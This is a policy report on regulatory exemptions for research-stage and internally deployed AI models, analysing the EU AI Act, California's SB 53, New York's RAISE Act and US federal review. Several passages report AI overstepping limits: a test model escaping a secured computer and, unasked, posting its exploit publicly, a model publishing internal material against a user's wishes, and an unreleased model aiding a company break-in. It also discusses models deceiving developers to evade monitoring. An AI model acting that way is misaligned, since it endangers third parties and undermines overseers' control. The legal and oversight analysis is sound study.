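# Should research-stage AI systems be exempt from regulation, and under what controls?

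## What research-stage AI is and how a regulatory exemption works

A research-stage AI system is an AI model or system that its developer is still training, testing or studying and has not yet released to outside users. Under most AI laws, a developer's duties begin when it sells a system, publishes it or puts it to use, and many of these laws expressly exempt earlier research. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that build large language models, now run their newest models in-house for weeks or months before customers can use them, and Anthropic has at least one that it does not plan to release. Whether the law should treat all of this in-house activity as research, and on what terms, depends first on what the companies are doing with the models.

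### Four activities called research

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, carries out tasks in ways its developers reward. Developers save the weights during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes that model's abilities and hazards, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. At this stage, the model exists as several files, some with fewer safeguards than any version the public will get.

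Testing means running the model on set tasks to measure what it can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer or help someone make a weapon. Testers often want the helpful-only version for this, since they learn little about a model's ability when it refuses. Developers may share even a research-stage model with outside testers under agreement, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to government bodies and other groups.

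Scientific research uses the model only as an object of study. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's weights produce an answer. Others build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate flaw, to learn how such flaws arise and how to detect them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give these two as examples of what lawmakers mean by scientific research.

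Internal deployment means that the organisation that built a model makes it available for real work, but only to itself. The arrangement may be temporary or last for the model's whole life. The work may be legal drafting or personnel matters, as Pistillo (2026) notes in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the uses they consider most important: AI research, engineering, producing training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the company's core computing systems. Together, these tasks amount to building the next model. Charnock and colleagues would also count a model already on sale if its developer uses it for such tasks. There is some reason to do so, because the in-house copy may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions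 than the one customers use. The more common definition, from Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, covers only models available exclusively to the developing organisation.

The four activities overlap inside a company, although they are easy to tell apart on paper. For example, Anthropic staff made growing provisional use of several snapshots of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while late-stage training was still going on. A model that writes code for its successor is a working tool and, arguably, also part of an experiment. Kwon and Casper point out that such a model can pass from trial use to daily reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A law that exempts "research" without defining it therefore leaves the hardest judgement to the developer.

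### Why product law waits for release

Kwon and Casper trace the usual approach to assumptions that AI law inherited from product regulation: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that the danger lies in outside use, and that duties should begin at market entry. This works well enough for most goods. A kettle on a test bench can burn only the engineer, and its design may still change. Release gives the regulator a date, a fixed version to examine and a seller to hold responsible. It also brings in information that officials don't have to request, because users complain and researchers and competitors look for faults.

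When a company deploys a model internally, it can retrain the model on the company's code, connect it to new tools or split it into variants, and no single step looks like a launch. Some product laws, however, apply while a product is still experimental. Stix and colleagues reviewed seven fields with such rules, including pesticides, experimental aircraft, nuclear reactors and new drugs. In those fields, an experiment that goes wrong can hurt people long before anything is on sale.

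A research-stage model can do so too, most obviously through network access. During one behavioural test of an early version of Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, using an exploit to gain broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites. The model had no access to its own weights, and Anthropic says this was not a full escape. But Anthropic also counted "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, the model published internal technical material on a public page against the user's wishes. Those episodes seem to have harmed Anthropic more than anyone else. But Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI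 model had a key role in the break-in at another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

A model can also be stolen before it is released. Someone who copies the weights can strip out the safety training and run the model without the developer's controls. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one whose weights stay on company servers, and possibly harder. Released models therefore carry this risk too, but it begins at the research stage, with the first checkpoint worth stealing. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic acknowledged that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by taking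 the weights. It added that it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

Staff are another route to misuse, since they may have access to helpful-only versions of a model and, in some cases, may be able to change its instructions and the tools it can reach. This group can be large. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's contractors used its models for eleven months, up to April 2026, without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. This created an opportunity for misuse but isn't evidence that any occurred.

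Delaney and colleagues also describe a slower danger, in which a model helping to develop its successor, or a hostile employee using such a model, could corrupt the next generation's training data or tests. The damage might be hard to spot and might compound. It would then affect outsiders through a product released in the usual way.

### The gap between internal use and release

The usual historical example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had for about six months before its public launch in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues find that the period has since become shorter, though their figure of three weeks for GPT-5 is only a minimum. It measures how long METR, an independent evaluator, had access to the model, and OpenAI's own staff may well have had it longer.

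The dates for Mythos Preview are unusually exact because Anthropic published the day it opened the model to its staff. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced the model and gave access to a limited set of partners doing defensive security work. The general public did not get a model of that strength until June 2026, more than three months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. That public model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.

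The public learned of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release because the company announced a delay. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that internal evaluations could not rule out critical hacking ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the model's debut in September. How long OpenAI had been running the model before August is not publicly known.

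Some AI models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a risk report that revealed one such model, which Anthropic labels "Model 2". Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and it appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. The risk report covered the period up to 15 July and was published on 14 August, so Model 2 had probably been in use for a month or more before outsiders heard of it.

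| Model | In use or under test inside by | First wider access outside | Known gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | about September 2022 | March 2023, public | about six months (Delaney and colleagues) |
| GPT-5 | July 2025 at the latest | August 2025, public | at least three weeks (Delaney and colleagues) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners | six weeks (Anthropic) |
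| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 at the latest | from 3 September 2026, selected organisations first | at least 27 days (Axios) |
| Model 2 | probably 15 July 2026 at the latest | none planned | open-ended (Axios) |

The gap can also be measured in capability, which is perhaps a better measure than time. By late November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had put on sale, according to insiders interviewed by Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. An unreleased research version of Claude had just produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models, the most capable of their time, and deploy them only internally. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *AI Researchers'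 Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports earlier interviews about what companies would do with models able to do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models in-house and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but companies have a commercial reason to keep such models in-house, because selling them also speeds up competitors.

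### Exclusions, exemptions, sandboxes and silence

People use "exemption" loosely for several legal arrangements that leave a regulator with very different powers.

A scope exclusion places an activity entirely outside a law, with no conditions to meet. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

A conditional exemption lifts some regulatory duties only while stated conditions are met. For example, a drug company may test an unapproved medicine on patients only if it sends the US Food and Drug Administration the trial protocol before testing and the results during testing.

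A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme for testing a product under relaxed rules for a limited time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has run one since 2016, where firms test new financial services on real customers.

Sometimes no effective rule exists even though nobody chose to grant an exemption. Kwon and Casper find such a gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. It would ban the deployment of models that fail to comply, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model that stays in the developer's custody.

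In practice, a scope exclusion and a conditional exemption differ in what the regulator learns. Under a scope exclusion, the developer judges for itself whether it qualifies. Kwon and Casper describe the circular problem this creates. An official needs to know a model's training computation, capabilities and uses to establish that the law applies, but cannot demand those facts until the law applies. The American bill includes a power to demand code and weights, but even that is of little use to an official who does not know the model exists. A conditional exemption can avoid this problem because the developer has to come forward to claim it.

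### The parts of a controlled exemption

A conditional exemption for AI research would have four parts. Entry conditions are what a developer must show before the exemption begins. Limits on use restrict what the model may do and who may use it during the exemption. Reporting requirements make the developer update the regulator at intervals and after a serious incident. The sunset is the date or event at which the exemption ends unless it is renewed.

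Companies already impose some of these entry conditions and limits on themselves. Before opening Mythos Preview to its staff, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Both companies have also set limits. OpenAI moved its more capable models into isolated test environments with restricted network access and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks to build better monitoring.

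The Mythos Preview case also shows why a review before deployment is not enough. The model passed its review, but Anthropic later wrote that when it first deployed early versions internally, it had not known how much risk they posed, because its automated tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers. It learned from incidents in real use, and reporting is meant to pass on that kind of knowledge. However, incidents can be reported only if someone notices them. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that by the company's own account, the earliest of a later set of testing incidents went undetected for roughly three months.

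These voluntary measures have no equivalent of the sunset, which is the hardest part of an exemption to apply to AI. A research exemption would most obviously end when the model is released, but under that rule Model 2's exemption would never end.

Three camps disagree about how much of this the law should require. The first would start legal duties at release, when outsiders can use a model, and leave earlier research free. The second would apply legal duties to the most powerful models as soon as their developer starts using them internally, even if it never releases them. The third supports a controlled exemption, which would relieve research-stage systems of some duties, on stated conditions and until a stated end point.

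## What European Union law exempts, and where research ends

The European Union's AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases, because "putting into service", one of the two events that trigger a developer's duties, includes the developer's own use of a system. The Act otherwise appears to leave research before release free of these duties. Whether it covers unreleased models depends on a few paragraphs of Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, and on its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law. Recitals do not bind courts, but they guide how courts interpret the binding text.

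### Two exclusions with different triggers

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts any AI system or model built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with its output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. That work must still comply with other EU law, and this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

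The scientific exclusion in Article 2(6) depends on a system's purpose, so it can cover a finished system in daily use indefinitely, provided that its makers and users intend it only for science. The development exclusion in Article 2(8) applies until a product goes on sale or into service, and a company may rely on it even while building a purely commercial product. Neither exclusion requires the developer to notify anyone, so both are scope exclusions.

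Both exemptions, Articles 2(6) and 2(8), remain in place after the 2026 revision of the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July to simplify the rules. It rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2, on product law and data protection, and added one on overlapping product rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to either exemption.

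### Whether a company's own use counts

Under the Act, a developer is a provider if it markets a system, or puts it into service, under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds the software, tools and permissions that let it act on something. The Act covers providers of AI systems when they place a system on the market or put it into service. For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. Much of the disagreement over internal deployment comes from that omission.

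Pistillo starts with the Act's definition of putting into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making something available, with or without payment. The definition of an AI system also does not depend on whether its users are insiders or customers. A company that gives its own coding agent to staff in a European office would therefore have put it into service. This is Pistillo's plainest argument, since "own use" is in the binding text.

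Pistillo finds further support in the rules on where people use a system. The Act covers deployers in the Union wherever the developer built the system, so an American company's internal tool could come within scope if its European staff use it. It also covers providers and deployers outside the Union when someone uses the system's output inside it. Pistillo's example is a foreign company that runs an AI system for research abroad and sends the results to European colleagues, who use them in their work. Read literally, this rule would bring a system under the Act because of a single shared result, but a court may not go that far.

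Using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. EU product guidance interprets "commercial activity" broadly, and the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But Pistillo doubts this reading, because it departs from the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave little difference between the Act's two triggers.

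For general-purpose models, Pistillo relies more on recital 97. A bare model is of little use to a company until staff connect it to data, tools and computers, which makes it part of a system. Putting that system into service brings it under the Act. Under recital 97, a model that a provider has built into its own system then counts as placed on the market, so the duties for general-purpose models apply too. Pistillo adds that any other result would be odd, because the Act would govern a company's internal use of narrow AI systems but not of its most capable models. Pistillo concedes that this gap might fit the rest of the Act, which already places lighter duties on general-purpose models than on systems.

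The case against starts with Article 2(1), which mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for general-purpose models. A court could apply that wording literally. Article 3(63) also supports this case, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that never sells a model could argue that the model never leaves this stage.

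Recital 97 also provides that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this passage only in a footnote, but it helps both sides. It implies that the Act covers some internal use, since the exception would otherwise be pointless, and it gives companies a defence. A model that tidies internal documents would probably qualify for the exception, while one that screens job applicants would not. A model that helps to build the next commercial model is harder to classify. It contributes directly to a product, but the company could argue that it is not essential because engineers would have built the product anyway, only more slowly.

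The 2026 amendments offer weak evidence that the Act covers systems that companies use themselves but do not sell. Under the new Article 75(1), the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It supervises the deployers of those systems only if they are the provider itself or part of the same group, so lawmakers evidently expected some companies to use their own systems. But the clause divides work between the AI Office and national authorities, and it would make sense even if the Act covered only systems that are also on sale.

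The Act probably covers an internal AI system that a company's European staff use for ordinary work. Its coverage of the general-purpose model inside that system is less certain because it depends on a recital. A developer can also weaken nearly all of these arguments by keeping the system and its output outside the Union. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, also calls the matter an open question.

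The question has since become practical. Andrš (2026) wrote *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* in response to an unreleased OpenAI model's role in the Hugging Face break-in, warning companies that the Act may cover models they keep in-house. In October, Euronews linked the rules' first enforcement test to events inside AI companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), so the Commission may have to take a position.

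### Three tests of "sole purpose"

If the Act does cover internal deployment, developers will want to use the scientific exclusion, which is narrow. Pistillo reads "specifically" and "sole" in Article 2(6) to mean that science must be the only reason for both building and using the system. Recital 25 supports this reading by keeping any other system used for research under the Act. The recital also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which gets only the development exclusion and so loses protection once the system is in service.

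A university model is the easiest case, though less easy than one might expect. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) work through four medical examples in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (npj Digital Medicine).

| Scenario | Does Article 2(6) apply? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for laboratory research | Yes | Science is the only purpose throughout |
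| A hospital's research unit builds a lung-cancer system and uses it in routine care | No | The use goes beyond research |
| A university buys a company's lung-cancer system and uses it only for research | No | The company did not build it solely for research |
| Developers start a melanoma detector for hospital patients, then finish it and use it only for research | Unclear | The purpose changed during development |

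The Act applies to a tool that a university buys but not to one it builds itself, even if the two are used for identical work. A university that runs its experiments on a company's general-purpose model would face the same problem, because Article 2(6) exempts AI only if it is both built and used for science. Recital 109 would excuse people who "develop or use" such models for scientific research, but Pistillo notes that a recital cannot override an article.

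Pistillo also suggests that a system made only for research might qualify for the exemption even when the model inside it has other uses, because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models". Another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view. If Pistillo is right, companies too could use the exemption by putting a commercial model inside a research-only system.

Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model built purely for research loses the exclusion retroactively if someone later finds a commercial use for it, or whether it may never be used outside research. Public funders often require universities to share results with industry, and some require a company as a partner from the start, so the problem could arise even when everyone acts in good faith.

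A company model that helps train its successor should fail the test. Anthropic's Model 2, for instance, has several uses, and much of what it helps build is presumably meant for sale. A commercial company's model can still pass, however. Google DeepMind worked with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute on a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, which Pistillo gives as an example of purely scientific use.

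The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes trials in a pilot plant and scaling up production. Pistillo draws two tests from this, based on the scale of the work and its purpose. Work on model organisms, which are models deliberately made with flaws so that researchers can study them, would count as scientific research, while work to get more computing out of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

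Pistillo points out several obvious limits to the analogy with chemicals. Small scale is a poor test of what counts as research, because the Large Hadron Collider is huge and plainly science. Purpose is not a much clearer guide, since a general finding about how models learn may end up in the next product. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also weighs against a narrow definition, as its recital 159 interprets scientific research broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded work.

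In a dispute, a company would presumably cite the GDPR and a regulator would cite REACH. Even on the GDPR's broad reading, a model that also drafts contracts has more than one purpose. A company could avoid this problem by training a separate model solely for AI research, and the case would then depend entirely on whether building better AI is science.

The development exclusion helps such a company less than it may seem to. Pistillo points out that Article 2(8) concerns research on a model, not research done by a model. Training the successor is development work and stays outside the Act, but the older model writing the code is already in use. Use and development are harder to separate when a company uses a model while still evaluating it, as Anthropic did with snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would apply to the use but perhaps not to the evaluation, although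 the same staff may have been doing both in the same session.

In a hospital trial, the developer would rely on the exclusion in Article 2(8), which does not cover real-world testing. Meszaros and colleagues conclude that a doctor cannot act on the system's recommendations while the exclusion applies. If the hospital wants to test the system on patients, the Act's separate testing rules require the patients' consent and the authorities' approval. The 2026 amendments extended those rules to products such as medical devices, although the main duties for high-risk AI in such products do not begin until August 2028.

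"Silent mode" is harder to classify. The system listens in a hospital room and sends data to the developer's laboratory, but shows the doctors nothing. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. According to Meszaros and colleagues, a diagnostic system running silently may therefore still count as being tested for diagnosis, in which case the Act's requirements would apply. Testing only the hardware or the data link could remain part of development. The Act does not define "real-world conditions", which also matters outside medicine. An AI agent that a company tests with live internet access is arguably outside the laboratory too, wherever its servers are.

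### The charge of regulatory arbitrage

Meszaros and colleagues warn that this vagueness invites regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit gaps or unclear wording to escape stricter rules. The legal scholar Liane Colonna had already raised the concern in the title of her paper, *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?* The simplest method is to label a commercial model "research" during development, avoid the early compliance costs and change the label later.

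Developers could also get round the limit on real-world testing in more elaborate ways. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a company that splits up a diagnostic platform and puts its image-processing model through an approved trial, while two undeclared diagnostic models in the laboratory benefit from it. Another developer might feed small amounts of live data into what it calls a simulation. A Belgian company might collect data at home and hire an Indian company to test the model on patients in India.

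The paper argues that such schemes would probably fail, because the Act applies to any system that affects people in the EU. This is less convincing for the Indian trial, whose patients are all outside the EU. A regulator would have to apply the Act to it through the Belgian company, perhaps by treating the test results as output used in the EU.

These are all thought experiments, and Meszaros and colleagues do not report a real company doing any of them. They also worry about the opposite mistake, that regulators could read the exclusions too strictly and treat real science as commerce. A university or charity that gives away a model for predicting disease or responding to disasters might then face the full Act, and some researchers might move to countries with looser rules. Such an exclusion can hardly avoid both errors, because it depends on the work's purpose rather than its danger.

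### What the Code of Practice asks before release

Some duties concern the period before release. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the Commission published in 2025, sets out how providers can meet this requirement. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Apollo Research notes that several companies have signed.

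As Pistillo reports, the Code applies to a model's entire life, including development before it goes on the market. Signatories agree to continue developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of such risk. A regulator would learn a good deal about internal use from signatories' reports on a model. Signatories must describe how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also outline how they intend to develop it further over the next six months, and whether they will use other AI systems to do so.

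However, these duties apply only to models that the Act covers. If a company is preparing a model for sale, development is the first stage of a lifecycle that the Act will govern. If the company never intends to sell the model, whether the Act applies again depends on whether internal use counts. Pistillo rightly separates these questions, because a duty to assess a model before release does not imply that the Act covers models with no planned release. But the Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, which suggests that its drafters had internal use in mind.

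According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, following the Code also does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### Missing guidance and a missing definition

Official guidance could settle some of these cases. In a notice about the AI Act guidance it planned for 2026, the European Commission acknowledged that stakeholders wanted more detail on how to use the research exemptions. As of early December, it appears not to have issued guidance on them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission did publish draft guidelines in May on which systems count as high-risk.

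EU law has no general definition of scientific research either. Article 3(23) of REACH defines scientific research and development, but only for chemicals. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, overlooks this in writing that no EU instrument defines research in its binding articles, though the point seems to hold for information law. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* traces special treatment for research back to a 1992 directive on rental and lending, and finds little formal definition in EU legislation to guide its interpretation.

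The GDPR may be the first of these laws to define scientific research. The Commission proposed a definition in November 2025 as a new Article 4(38), in a separate Digital Omnibus from the one that amended the AI Act. It was still a proposal when Wyber wrote in late September 2026. Wyber thinks the definition could become a reference point for other EU laws. If it were as broad as the GDPR's present recital, it would help AI companies that describe their development work as science. It would not change the word "sole" in Article 2(6) of the AI Act, so a model used for both a company's research and its paperwork would still not qualify.

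## What American and other laws ask of models used only inside a company

European law leaves open whether developers have duties for models they use only internally, but California and New York impose such duties by statute. California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The duties for internal use are lighter than those for release. For the most part, a company must write its own safety rules, follow them and send short reports to the state. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements.

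### California's duties before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

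Neither test depends on release, so a company can come under the Act as soon as it begins a big enough training run. But under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory that never sells anything could escape nearly all the duties on internal use, however powerful its model.

Under SB 53, developers "deploy" a model when they let outsiders use, change or copy it, or combine it with other programs. Sharing a model with a third party mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. A developer can therefore let an outside evaluator such as METR test an unreleased model without triggering the duties of deployment. Giving partners an early version to use in their own work probably does count. On that reading, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview when it gave the model to selected partners.

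By the time it deploys a model, a developer must publish a transparency report covering such things as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The Act requires no report of this kind for a model used only inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

The duties for internal use come mainly from the frontier AI framework that every large developer must write, publish and follow. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

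The Act leaves the content of these measures to the company. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that neither state expressly requires a specific test. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since the state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules but has little control over what those rules are.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers research-stage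 models because it includes "development" and "storage."

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, unless they set another "reasonable schedule" and inform the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

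### What counts as an incident in California

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Three kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. Stealing an unreleased model's weights would therefore not be reportable unless it led to death or injury. If a model broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the break-in alone would not be reportable.

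The fourth kind of incident requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes such behaviour only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If researchers build a test to find out whether a model will deceive them, and it does, they need not report it. This is sensible, because otherwise the developers who tested most thoroughly would have the most incidents to report. But if the model deceives them during a test of its coding ability, the exclusion should not apply, because that test wasn't designed to elicit deception. The exclusion also does not apply to the three kinds of incident that involve harm.

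The developer is still the first to judge what a test was for, and much alarming behaviour is not deceptive. The early version of Mythos Preview that broke out of a secured computer was following instructions, and it posted its exploit openly. Anthropic would probably not have had to report either act under this definition.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they face no stated fine for failing to report.

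Outsiders can see little of what happens inside a company, so SB 53 also relies on staff to report problems. Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who uses an unreleased model every day but has no safety role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

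### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) copies California's main definitions almost word for word, so it has the same carve-out for outside evaluators and exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception. The two laws differ mostly in how each state administers its law.

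| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt when doing academic research on AI models |
| Registration of large developers | None | Required before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
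| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff with responsibility for incident risk | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The university exemption is the only clause in either law that exempts research as such. It covers accredited colleges and universities in New York, and a separate clause exempts Empire AI, an academic computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California has no equivalent. The exemption depends partly on who does the work, so a company's interpretability team is not exempt when it runs the same experiment as a university laboratory. The exemption may matter little in practice,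 because few universities, if any, could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

Registration is a more important difference. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, so this duty begins during development. The state opened its registration portal in November, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. The same month, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A disclosure statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The statute does not require a list of models, so officials can use the register to identify companies to question but not to find out what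 those companies are running.

The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. A company might avoid it by training a model elsewhere and denying its New York staff access, much as a developer might keep a system out of the European Union. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the Act and may add reporting requirements. It could presumably use these powers to define "extensive" internal use or to ask for a list of internal models. By contrast, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to three definitions of who and what the state's law covers, and the definition of "deploy" is not among them.

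Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

### The federal government's voluntary review

The federal review of frontier models began with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model reaches that level, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

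Pillsbury adds that developers can ask about models still under development, so the review can start at the research stage. But the access period is counted back 30 days from a release, and a company that plans to keep a model to itself has no release date. It also has no obligation to approach the government.

The administration finalised the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns.

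The White House's AI vetting plan reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as covering models from American companies, while Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, emphasise the models' lower cost. The exemption seems backwards for controlling research-stage systems, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that others have copied. A government warning can therefore make much difference only before the weights are published.

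Critics dispute that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only", and Conner also describes a de facto licensing system. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. All these models were on the market or about to be. Officials have less leverage over a company that is content to keep a model in-house, because they can't pressure it by delaying a launch.

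The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, so it gives officials no legal power over a model that a company keeps in-house.

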